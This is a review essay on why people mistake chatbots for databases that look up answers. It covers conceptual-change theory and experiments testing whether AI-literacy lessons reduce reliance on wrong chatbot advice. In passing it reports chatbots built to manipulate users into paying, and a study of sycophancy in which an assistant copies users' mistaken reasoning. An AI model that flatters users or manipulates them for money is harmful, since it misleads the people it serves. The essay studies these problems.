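Such a test would need regular updating, since the right answers depend on the model and on whether it searches, and newer models decline to answer more often. It would also partly reward experience, because a person who has received two fake references will predict a third without understanding how the chatbot produces them. Researchers could separate experience from understanding by including situations that are new to the respondent. Someone who has only seen fake references has no particular reason to expect a fake court case, quotation or web address unless they know that the chatbot composes all of them in the same way.

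## Why is a probabilistic process hard to grasp, and what changes such beliefs?

Someone can explain that a chatbot calculates the next word and later describe it fetching answers from a database, as one of Degachi and colleagues' interviewees did. Science teachers often see the same thing when a student passes a test on Newton's laws and still thinks that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it. Correcting such a belief takes what researchers call conceptual change, which is replacing or restructuring the mistaken idea rather than just adding a fact to it. Their theories come mostly from physics and biology lessons, so applying them to chatbots takes some inference.

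To compare the theories, it is enough to ask what a user should think of a single answer from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time.

If a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, a user with no other information should sensibly put the chance that a given answer is correct at about 90%. But accuracy can differ by type of question. Suppose that 80 of every 100 questions concern common knowledge, and the chatbot gets 78 of them right. The other 20 concern obscure details, and it gets 12 right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but it is 97.5% for common knowledge and 60% for obscure details. A user who understands sampling would ask which kind of question this was, and wouldn't expect the wording of the answer to help them judge whether it is correct.

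### Why the old idea survives a correction

In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), Posner, Strike and colleagues borrowed a theory of learning from the philosophy of science, especially Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. In their theory, students, like scientists, usually fit new observations into the ideas they already have. They reorganise their central ideas only when they are dissatisfied with the old idea and find the new one intelligible, plausible at first sight, and fruitful, meaning that it explains more than the puzzle that prompted the change.

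The paper illustrates this with interviews in which physics students and instructors thought aloud while solving special relativity problems about moving clocks. One student, working on a problem in which two clocks show different times according to the theory, asked, "Time only goes at one rate, right?" She then read a derivation of the result and still believed in absolute time. She came to terms with the result by comparing time to potential energy, whose value depends on where one sets zero. A tutor on the course accepted that moving rods shorten but treated the shortening as a matter of perception. Posner and colleagues warn that learners and teachers can both mistake understanding a theory's parts for understanding the whole.

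Showing people an anomaly, something their idea can't explain, also often fails to change their minds, because they can doubt the observation, call it irrelevant, treat it as a separate case, or reinterpret it to fit. For example, a user who receives a reference to an article that doesn't exist can still believe that the chatbot looks up its answers. The user may decide that they searched badly for the article, that the error hardly matters because the rest of the answer was good, that chatbots are hopeless with references but fine otherwise, or that the chatbot's database has a faulty entry.

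A user who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers will take 90% accuracy to mean that nine in ten stored records are correct. This user will trust an answer just as much as someone who understands sampling does, but will then ask whether the chatbot's source is good, without realizing that there may be no source.

In *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, the psychologist Michelene Chi (2005) tries to explain why some mistaken ideas are much harder to change than others. She compares the circulation of blood with the spread of dye through water, which both look like flows. In circulation, the parts have different jobs, act in order and cause the flow directly, as when the heart pumps blood. In diffusion, no molecule has the job of spreading the dye. Dye and water molecules all move at random, and because more dye molecules start on one side, more of them happen to move away from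 it than back. Chi calls circulation a direct process and diffusion an emergent one.

Students who misunderstand circulation have some details wrong, which ordinary teaching can correct. Students who misunderstand diffusion tend to think that dye molecules in water travel towards the clear part and stop when the colour is even. They treat an emergent process as a direct one, so they fit each further detail into the wrong kind of explanation.

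Sampling only partly fits Chi's emergent category. In Chi's list of ten contrasts between direct and emergent processes, the steps of a direct process occur in sequence and depend on one another. A language model also draws tokens in sequence, and each draw depends on the ones before it. But sampling fits the emergent side of other contrasts on the list. No single step has a true answer as its goal, and the same procedure produces true and false sentences, so a false sentence need not come from a malfunction. Chi also called the theory speculative and had not yet systematically tested whether students misread emergent processes as direct ones.

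Even as an analogy, it explains much about how people treat errors. In a direct process, a bad result has a specific cause. A user who hears "90%" may therefore look for what goes wrong in the other 10%, such as an outdated page, an overloaded server or a badly worded question. If none of these seems to apply, the user trusts the answer completely.

In *Learning About Emergence and Heat Transfer*, Chi proposes teaching the missing category before the particular case. Chi observes that students easily move the whale from "fish" to "mammal" because most already know what a mammal is. The wrong options in the Searchlight poll were all familiar: a database (chosen by 45%), a script and a person typing. Far fewer people are familiar with a process that composes likely text without retrieving a stored record, so many lack the category they need to understand the correction.

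People who learn part of a new idea often combine it with what they already believe. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, found that when children who think the earth is flat hear that it is round, some imagine a flattened sphere and some a hollow one. Vosniadou and Brewer (1994), in *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle*, describe older children who believed that the sun and moon both circle a motionless earth every 24 hours. Children reached the scientific picture of the earth's shape only after reinterpreting the assumptions behind their first one. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) explain, in terms close to Chi's, that the child has to move the earth from the category of ordinary physical objects, which need support and have an up and a down, to the category of astronomical objects.

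A likely hybrid belief about chatbots is that they predict the next word by finding it in a database. For the 90%, the hybrid might be that the chatbot looks up nine answers in ten and guesses the tenth. A user who believes this will search an answer for signs of a lookup, such as an exact figure, a confident tone or a link, but a sampled answer can contain all three. This belief would also be hard to change, because chatbots with web search do look some things up and not others.

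### What people take a probability to mean

A user who accepts that a chatbot samples its words still has to work out what a probability means for a single answer. In *Informal conceptions of probability*, Konold (1989) interviewed 16 undergraduates and found that some treated every question about chance as a request to predict the next event. They made a yes-or-no prediction and afterwards judged it right or wrong. Konold called this the outcome approach and observed that it is reasonable enough in everyday decisions.

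A problem about a painted die shows where people's grasp of probability fails. The die has five black sides and one white side, and someone rolls it six times. Which is more likely, six blacks, or five blacks and one white?

- Six blacks: (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.335
- Five blacks and one white: 6 × (5/6)⁵ × (1/6) ≈ 0.402

In *Inconsistencies in Students' Reasoning about Probability*, Konold, Pollatsek and colleagues (1993) report that seven of twelve undergraduates chose six blacks. One of the seven reasoned that because each roll is separate and black is the likely result of each, black will come up every time.

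The same reasoning works badly with a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, each with a 90% chance of being right, and its errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while the chance that exactly one is wrong is about 0.39. A user with the outcome approach asks whether each answer will be right, decides that it will because 90% is close to certain, and accepts all ten. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but accepting all ten amounts to predicting no errors, when one error is the most likely result. If an answer turns out wrong, the same user may conclude that the 90% figure was false.

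The phrase "90% right" also leaves unclear what the 90% refers to. Many people in European cities take "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" to mean that it will rain 30% of the time. A chatbot user could likewise think that every answer is 90% true. "About one in ten answers to questions like this is wrong" is longer but less likely to be misread that way.

People also expect small samples to look like the whole they come from. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this habit representativeness, and Konold and colleagues tested for it with coins. They showed high school and university students four sequences of heads and tails, such as THHTH and HTHTH, and asked which was the most likely result of five flips. Each sequence has a probability of 1/32, and 72% of the students correctly answered that all were equally likely. When the researchers then asked which was least likely,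 only 38% said they were all equally likely, while 29% picked HTHTH and 23% picked THTTT.

When Konold and colleagues changed one word in the question, half the students who had seemed to understand chance no longer seemed to. The researchers think many students took the first question as a request for a prediction, and chose "equally likely" to mean that anything could happen. The second question didn't suit that reading, so these students judged by how typical each sequence looked. A single multiple-choice question could therefore mislead anyone testing a lesson on chatbots.

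Representativeness leads people to treat a short run of a chatbot's answers as a measurement of its accuracy. A user who has had ten correct answers may decide that the system is practically always right, or that a mistake must be due. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time gives ten correct answers in a row about 35% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time does so about 11% of the time. The run is therefore slight evidence that the chatbot is the better one, and almost no evidence that the eleventh answer will be right if it concerns something more obscure.

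### What teaching achieves

The best-tested method is the refutation text, which states a mistaken idea, rejects it, and gives the correct explanation. One example in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) states that many people believe the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered species, then denies this and explains that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. The paper's meta-analysis pools the results of 44 comparisons with 3,869 people. Readers of refutation texts did better than others by 0.41 standard deviations (g = 0.41).

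A larger meta-analysis by Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, pools 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Refutation texts raised accurate beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations and lowered inaccurate ones by 0.38, compared with texts on the same content that didn't refute anything. These gains from naming the mistake are in addition to what people learn from a plain explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 puts the average reader of a refutation text ahead of about 64% of the readers of an ordinary one.

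Effects vary widely around the average. Danielson and colleagues calculate that the effect on accurate beliefs in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.53 and 1.26. They examined 26 features of the studies, including the topic, the length of the text and the delay before the test, and none explained the differences. They found no sign that refutations widely backfire by making a myth more familiar, which had been a common worry.

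In the few studies that measured attitudes, refutation texts had an effect of only 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a text might correct someone's account of a chatbot without changing their trust in it. The evidence is also thin for people who read on their own, because only four studies took place outside normal lessons with no teacher or other authority present. Their combined effect is 0.58 by one method of calculation and 0.24 by another, and the smaller figure is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. Danielson and colleagues note that most researchers in the field expect changing deeply rooted concepts to take longer, more interactive teaching than a single text.

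The teaching card "ChatGPT is not a database" in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* is a refutation text for this belief. Based on the figures above, it should work better than a card that only described next-word prediction, though probably not by much.

The writer of a refutation also has to guess what the reader believes, and people hold the lookup theory in many versions, from keyword rules to human helpers behind the scenes. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) argues for having a language model talk to each learner instead, because it can respond to what that person has just said and point out contradictions. Someone would have to check the tutor's explanations for errors, because the model would generate those by sampling too.

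Teaching about chance has a more disputed record. According to Konold and colleagues, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his associates claim that undergraduates can learn basic ideas, such as the law of large numbers, in about half an hour. Konold's group accepts that people know a good deal about chance, but says this knowledge is in disconnected pieces, and different problems bring out different pieces. A student may therefore learn the law of large numbers in one setting and not think of it in another.

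Simulation is the obvious way to connect calculated probabilities with observed results. Students flip coins or run a program many times and compare the two. Konold, Madden and colleagues criticise the usual form of this lesson, in which teachers present the calculation and the trials side by side and hope students will see the results converge on the calculated probability.

A short classroom demonstration may not show that a model samples. The model in the Canberra example gives the right capital a probability of 0.90, so a teacher who runs the prompt three times will get Canberra every time in 73% of lessons, and the class will see what looks like a lookup. Ten runs give exactly nine Canberras only 39% of the time. The pattern becomes dependable with about a thousand runs, which give between 881 and 919 Canberras roughly 95% of the time. A short demonstration therefore works better with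 an obscure question, where the model's probability is spread over many answers. Even a perfect demonstration can mislead, because the results converge on the model's probabilities, which may favor a wrong answer.

*Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) tested a more hands-on approach, in which students trained a small language model themselves. Before and afterwards, 162 of them explained why such models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Mentions of misconceptions, such as that the model searches the web or mistranslates from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10. Many students now blamed a training set that was too small. That is a real cause of errors and a clearly better explanation than web searches, but Vosniadou's work would also lead one to expect it from people who have only partly changed their understanding. Someone who thinks that errors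 come only from too little data might expect a model trained on the entire internet to make none. The researchers say that the exercise does not produce complete mental models.

### Old ideas under new ones

A successful lesson may not remove the old idea. The theory Schroeder and Kucera use to explain refutation texts assumes that nothing in long-term memory disappears, so the old idea and its correction both remain. In this theory, learning means the correction becomes more likely to come to mind.

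Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel, psychologists at Occidental College, tested whether scientific knowledge replaces people's initial intuitions. They presented an early version as *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011) and published the main paper in 2012. According to Scientific American, 150 college students judged 200 statements as true or false while the researchers recorded their speed and accuracy. Some statements agreed with both science and intuition, and others with only one. Shtulman and Young give a typical pair in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight". Both are true, but people are slower to confirm the one about bubbles and make more mistakes on it. Occidental College's *Science Fact or Fiction* quotes the 2012 paper's conclusion that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions".

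If the lookup belief behaves in the same way, a person who has learned about sampling will explain it correctly in a quiz but, when in a hurry, treat a fluent paragraph with a precise date in it as a record. The interviewee who slipped back to describing a database may have been doing this. *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* reports a related limit. Participants could use a correction to resist the same misconception in a second text if they read the second text soon afterwards, but not after a longer gap.

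The lookup belief may be weaker than the beliefs Shtulman and Valcarcel studied. Children form ideas about weight and motion over years of handling things. Most people have used chatbots for only a few years, and many who choose "database" in a poll may never have thought about the matter. But they have used search engines for decades, and a chatbot resembles one. Researchers could test how strong the belief is by adapting the speed test. "A chatbot can name a book that nobody wrote" and "A novelist can name a book that nobody wrote" are both true. If people who have taken a course on chatbots confirm the first more slowly, the old belief still affects their thinking.

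### What to expect from "it predicts the next word"

Each theory implies a particular weakness in a lesson that consists only of that sentence. The sentence gives learners no reason to be dissatisfied with the lookup theory, because it neither mentions that theory nor shows it failing. It is intelligible only on the surface, since learners can repeat it without seeing that invented references follow from it. It also isn't very plausible to most people, because chatbots explain tax forms every day and a system that merely predicts words doesn't seem capable of that.

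Chi's work suggests that learners will fit the sentence into a category they already have. Forecasters and gamblers predict with an outcome in mind and try to get it right, so a learner could picture a chatbot that knows the question, aims at the true answer and occasionally misses. Readers with the outcome approach would see each answer as a prediction that is either right or wrong, and with a success rate of 90% they would assume that this one is right. Other learners would combine prediction with retrieval and picture a system that finds the next word in its database.

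A lesson would probably improve answers a lot on questions that contain the words "next word", and much less on questions that ask people to predict a model's behaviour, such as whether ten users who ask for an obscure person's birthday will get the same date. The gain should be smallest for fabrications the lesson never mentioned, especially when people have to decide quickly. A refutation would do somewhat better if it named the belief that chatbots look up their answers, acknowledged that some also search the web, and explained why a reference can look perfect and not exist.

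Posner's and Chi's theories disagree about what to add next. Under Posner's theory, the teacher should produce an anomaly that learners can't explain away, for instance by sending a chatbot the same obscure question five times, with search switched off, and getting five different answers. If Chi is right, learners who lack the right category will explain even this away, perhaps by saying that the database was updating, so the teacher should first spend time on simple random processes that have no plan behind them. An experiment could compare the demonstration alone, the lessons on random processes alone, and the two together. Chi's theory implies that the demonstration alone should change most people's predictions about a new kind of question very little.

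## Does a lesson on how chatbots work stop people accepting wrong answers?

If the theories of conceptual change are right, a lesson on next-word prediction should improve people's quiz answers more than it changes what they do with a chatbot's advice. To test this, researchers need to give the lesson to some people and not others, give everyone advice that is sometimes wrong, and record what they accept. Only a few such experiments exist for chatbots, and most are small.

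Many studies of AI lessons measure only questionnaire answers or explanations. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, students trained a small model as a week's homework. The study recorded how they explained the model's errors, but not whether they accepted fewer of them. A trust questionnaire can't fill that gap, because someone who trusts a chatbot less might reject more of its wrong answers, more of its right ones, or both. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, separates trust from reliance because a high or low trust score can't by itself establish good judgement. Agreement with the AI is also ambiguous unless researchers separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. They did this in a 604-person follow-up to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, which compares descriptions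 of language models as machines, tools or companions.

Earlier studies, summarised by Puppart and Aru (2025) in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave researchers some reason to hope that teaching people about AI would help. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that over-reliance fell when a short text warned people that an AI system does worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) reported that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Among clinicians, those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended than those who called themselves "extremely familiar". But these experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust a chatbot that explains itself in fluent paragraphs differently.

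### A short text and eight puzzles

Puppart and Aru, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, invited 72 schools to take part, and ten agreed. In October 2024, 42 final-year pupils completed the study online. The researchers dropped five for reading the lesson in under 30 seconds and one for rushing the whole questionnaire. That left 19 pupils in the lesson group and 17 in the control group.

Both groups read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The lesson group then read that ChatGPT predicts the next word, with the example of completing "The dog is ___". Their text also covered how to write a prompt and the kinds of mistake ChatGPT makes, with screenshots of real examples, and ended with tips such as asking the same question several times. The lesson group read for 4.3 minutes on average and the control group for 0.9.

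Everyone then worked through eight puzzles for seventh and eighth grade from the Kangaroo mathematics competition. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o. Four answers were right, and four were wrong but looked trustworthy at first. One wrong answer was to a puzzle about people aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, and ChatGPT's working gave one of them the age of 6. Pupils chose whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined picked from four other options.

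| | Lesson | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Acceptance of right advice minus acceptance of wrong advice | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

The lesson group accepted wrong advice slightly less often, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Puppart and Aru give a p-value of .236, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the lesson did nothing. That figure appears to come from a one-sided test, and the two-sided test they used for under-reliance would give about .47. The rise in under-reliance is harder to attribute to chance (p = .025). The lesson group also did worse on the simple measure of discernment in the last row of the table.

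The experiment was far too small to rule out a useful effect on over-reliance. The usual way to express the size of an effect is d, the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread among individuals, and here d was about 0.25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / 0.0625 ≈ 250

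where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With about 18 people per group, the chance was only around 11%. The 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Dropping the five fast readers may also have tilted the comparison, since the researchers describe this filter only for the lesson text and so may have removed careless readers from one group only.

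The test favoured the lesson in one way, because the lesson included a warning that ChatGPT can get even simple mathematical and logical problems wrong. One of the lesson's screenshots even showed ChatGPT failing a puzzle from the same competition archive. But the test also put the lesson at a disadvantage. Pupils saw only screenshots, so they couldn't follow the tips to ask again or request the reasoning. They had to solve the puzzle themselves or judge the answer by reading it.

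Pupils who rejected wrong advice usually still didn't find the right answer. The 36 pupils made 144 decisions about wrong advice and rejected it 69 times. They then chose the right answer only 22 times, or 32%, when picking at random from the four options would have given 25%. Many evidently doubted the advice without having found the mistake. Pupils who took longer to decide rejected more advice, both wrong and right.

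On a four-point scale, the lesson group rated their understanding of how ChatGPT works at 3.37, against 2.77 in the control group. The groups hardly differed in how they rated their understanding of its limitations and risks (2.95 against 2.77). Puppart and Aru suspect that pupils already knew about the limitations, which would fit the American survey in which most people knew that chatbots make mistakes. The lesson apparently improved pupils' understanding of the mechanism but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. However, the text never mentioned or rejected the idea that a chatbot looks up its answers, so it was not a refutation text, and nobody tested whether the pupils' mental model had changed.

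Puppart and Aru are unsure why under-reliance rose. People are known to turn against algorithms after seeing them err, but Puppart and Aru doubt that this explains the rise, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. Over-reliance did fall by 7 points, though, which in a sample this small is statistically indistinguishable from a fall of 18, so a general aversion fits the data reasonably well. Part of the rise may also come from how the researchers counted. The lesson ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is no replacement for thinking, and a pupil who therefore did the puzzle alone counted as under-reliant whenever ChatGPT was right.

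### What extra suspicion costs

Whether the lesson helped or harmed depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A right decision means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so if w is the share of advice that is wrong,

share of right decisions = (1 − w) × share of right advice accepted + w × share of wrong advice rejected

Half the advice in the experiment was wrong (w = 0.5). The lesson group accepted 63.2% of the right advice and rejected 51.3% of the wrong advice, so it chose correctly 57% of the time. The control group accepted 80.9% of the right advice and rejected 44.1% of the wrong advice, so it chose correctly 62.5% of the time. If the chatbot were wrong a tenth of the time and these rates stayed the same, the lesson group would choose correctly 62% of the time and the control group 77%.

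| Share of advice that is wrong | Lesson group | Control group | Someone who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 77% | 90% |
| 50% | 57% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 71% | 55% | 55% | 29% |

If a chatbot is wrong a tenth of the time, the lesson lowers scores by 15 points, and a person who accepts all the advice does better than both groups. The lesson group does better than the other group only if more than 71% of the advice is wrong, and few people would keep using such a chatbot.

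This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but often they aren't. For every 100 answers from a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, the lesson leads people to reject about 16 more right answers and accept 0.7 fewer wrong ones. The lesson is worth giving only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could be true for a drug dose but is hardly ever true for homework.

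The calculation assumes that acceptance rates stay the same as the chatbot improves, which they probably wouldn't. People who see a chatbot succeed nine times in ten are likely to accept more of its answers, with or without a lesson. The researchers also picked wrong answers that looked convincing. And the 7-point fall in over-reliance is only a rough estimate. Even if the fall were 27 points, the most favourable end of its confidence interval, and under-reliance were as measured, the lesson would do more good than harm only when more than 39% of the advice is wrong. A lesson for people who use good chatbots has to make them suspicious of particular answers.

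### Teaching people where the errors are

Teachers often begin by showing learners mistakes made by AI. Fortune (2026) described a training day in Charleston, South Carolina, where an instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The audience laughed at the result, which labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth". This shows that AI tools make mistakes, but anyone who can read a map would spot these immediately. A wrong puzzle answer with tidy working looks just like a right one, and learners who have mostly seen obvious errors may not expect errors that are hard to spot.

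A lesson could instead teach people which kinds of question are riskier. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, the largest randomised trial so far with published results. They analysed data from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation of under four minutes about ChatGPT and health questions, a second looked at seven images with the same content, and a control group saw an official infographic on healthy eating. The researchers had developed the animation and images with six members of the public.

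Participants then rated, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try), whether they would ask ChatGPT each of seven health questions. Four were general, such as what gout is, and three called for clinical judgement about a person, such as whether the participant's uncle should take corticosteroids for gout.

| | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask riskier questions (out of 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
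| Intention to ask general questions (out of 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (out of 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (out of 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The animation lowered people's intention to ask riskier questions by about 0.7 standard deviations but didn't change their intention to ask general ones. The Estonian lesson failed to produce this selectivity. The result also shows that a trust score can mislead, because trust fell by more than half a point while people remained just as willing to use ChatGPT for the purposes the animation had presented as reasonable.

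However, nobody in the trial received an answer from ChatGPT, so participants had nothing to accept or reject. People who avoid risky questions will see fewer wrong answers, but avoiding wrong answers is different from recognising them. The seven questions also followed the lesson closely. The images included examples of questions to try and to avoid, and participants answered straight afterwards, so they had to remember a rule and apply it to a new case of the same kind. The lesson may also become outdated quickly. Ayre and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since gained web search, which removes some of the limitations they taught, although users still have to judge the sources.

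### Practice with a chatbot

Hands-on lessons let learners practise the behaviour researchers want to see. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in a French middle school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The workshop began with how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Pupils then discussed faulty answers together. In small groups, they received a goal and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt if necessary.

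Two days later, 76 workshop pupils and 40 others each did six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. Unknown to the pupils, half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% for the control group. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also varied more with the quality of the prompt, as they should. Their final answers, which they had to write in their own words, averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the control group.

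These results are better than the Estonian ones, but they concern accepting poor prompts, which is a different mistake from accepting wrong answers. The pupils' correctness judgements come closest to measuring reliance, and Clerc and colleagues analysed them only for prompts that pupils had accepted. The workshop may also have made pupils more suspicious of all prompts. They accepted fewer of the complete prompts as well (74.4% against 79.2%), and the analysis couldn't establish that the drop was larger for the incomplete ones. But workshop pupils didn't write worse answers when they replaced a good prompt with their own, whereas control pupils did.

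The study's design is a greater weakness. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop classes may already have been better at science, and the researchers had no prior measure of that. They also excluded 27 workshop pupils who were absent on the day of the test and may have been less keen. The control group had no alternative two-hour lesson, so extra attention from researchers could explain part of the difference. The final scores differed by one point out of 20, so any of these problems could matter.

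Practice can also change the advice people get, which a test with screenshots can't show. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes a study in which 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, consulted an AI assistant, and then decided on a final ranking. People who started with worse rankings received worse advice, because the model tended to reproduce their reasoning. Participants then had training in prompting, either general or focused on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. After training, the assistant copied wrong rankings less and its advice improved, but the users' initial errors still influenced it. Even a learner who judges answers well can therefore get a worse answer by including a mistaken guess in the question.

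Long training doesn't remove over-reliance either, at least among doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. Since only half of their recommendations contained errors, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

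Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped, and untrained physicians might have done far worse. But if a 20-hour course for professionals in their own field leaves so much room for error, there is little reason to expect more from a leaflet or a school assembly. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that pairs a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with a practical exercise using a chatbot.

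### Playing the part of the model

The most direct attempt to teach the mechanism by experience is the tutorial in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), in which people take the place of a language model in training for about 15 minutes. First they choose likely next tokens from a list with probabilities. Then they imitate example answers, and finally they choose between two acceptable answers according to a reward. A wrong choice raises their "loss", the penalty that real training is designed to lower.

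In December 2025, 274 American adults either took the tutorial or watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means and for no stated cause, and the third helped book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". Fan and colleagues counted a person as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

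The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion, with an odds ratio of 0.58. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The second chatbot got money from 32.4% of the control group, so the odds were 0.48. Multiplying by 0.58 gives odds of 0.28, or a probability of about 22%. If the overall ratio held in that scenario, the tutorial prevented persuasion for roughly one person in ten. The result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of .045 and a confidence interval for the ratio of 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 means no effect.

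Knowledge of sampling may not be why the tutorial helped people resist persuasion. People who took it rated their AI literacy higher, but the rating didn't predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 4.91 to 4.54 out of 7 after the video and from 5.13 to 4.70 after the tutorial, so lower trust can't explain the difference either. A simpler explanation is that people who have just practised a sales technique may recognise it when a chatbot tries it on them, whether or not they understand sampling. The tutorial included examples of manipulative text, had learners write persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed them how chatbots use emotional appeals and personal details. Fan and colleagues didn't test a version without this material.

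Resisting persuasion is also a different task from judging facts. Someone who suspects a sales pitch can decline without knowing whether its claims are true. To reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones, a person has to tell them apart, usually by checking. Researchers can count unjustified rejections of puzzle answers because each answer is right or wrong. In the persuasion experiment, however, a person who refused everything would have looked like the lesson's greatest success. Persuasion decreased for both the honest charity and the manipulative chatbot.

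Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43.18 against $60.82). But the second comparison probably rests on about a dozen people per group, and participants knew that they wouldn't lose any money. Another result may be more relevant to sampling and retrieval. When asked what they would use AI for, 44.4% of the tutorial group named finding information, compared with 50.5% of the control group. One would expect people who have learned that a model composes its answers to name this use less often, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

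### Questions before the final answer

Another approach is to make people stop and think, without explaining how chatbots work. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, randomly assigned 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university to answer 24 questions on logic, data and the credibility of claims. A third worked alone. The others gave a first answer, consulted ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4, without web search), and then gave a final answer. Before giving their final answer, half of the ChatGPT users had to write down their own reason for their answer, which part of ChatGPT's explanation had evidence behind it, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

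Students who answered these three questions accepted 39.7% of the wrong advice, while students who didn't answer them accepted 62.4%. This is by far the largest reduction in any of these studies, and the questions added about 18 seconds per task. Ren concludes that they helped students tell good advice from bad without making them reject all advice.

But the published averages are inconsistent. Among students who used ChatGPT without the questions, 66.3% of the advice was right and 33.7% was wrong. They accepted 62.4% of the wrong advice, so 21% of all their final answers were wrong advice they had accepted. Ren also reports that 59% of their final answers matched ChatGPT's advice, which leaves 38% that were right advice they had accepted. Their other right answers could only have come from rejecting wrong advice, which they did in about 13% of cases. Their final accuracy could therefore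 have been no higher than 51%, but Ren gives it as 72.4%. The figures for the other ChatGPT group conflict in the same way. Either at least one of these averages is wrong or they cover different sets of answers. The figures also imply that the students without the questions accepted right advice slightly less often than wrong advice (about 57% against 62%), which would be odd. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is a reason to study such questions further but only weak evidence of how well they work.

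Even if the effect is real, the students had the questions in front of them, and a lesson would have to get people to ask such questions unprompted. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) reports a relevant trial with 480 students in 24 classes at vocational institutions in Chongqing, China. Some classes practised a five-step decision-making routine over four weekly sessions, with fewer written cues each time, and some of these classes practised with a chatbot. Afterwards, without the cues, students judged ten fixed pieces of AI advice. Some were sound, and others contained a factual error, overlooked a constraint, clashed with the person's values or rested on too little information. A response counted as correct only if it had the right action, the right judgement and an adequate explanation.

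It is the largest classroom trial of its kind, but Xiong registered it only after completing it, and the registry entry of August 2026 contains no results. Xiong randomised whole classes, six of 20 students per condition, and students in the same class tend to resemble one another, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests. If 5% of the variation in scores lay between classes, 120 students would provide about as much information as 62 randomised individually. Dropout was also uneven between the two groups that had practised with a chatbot, as 114 of 120 students with the routine took the reliance test, compared with 103 of 120 without it.

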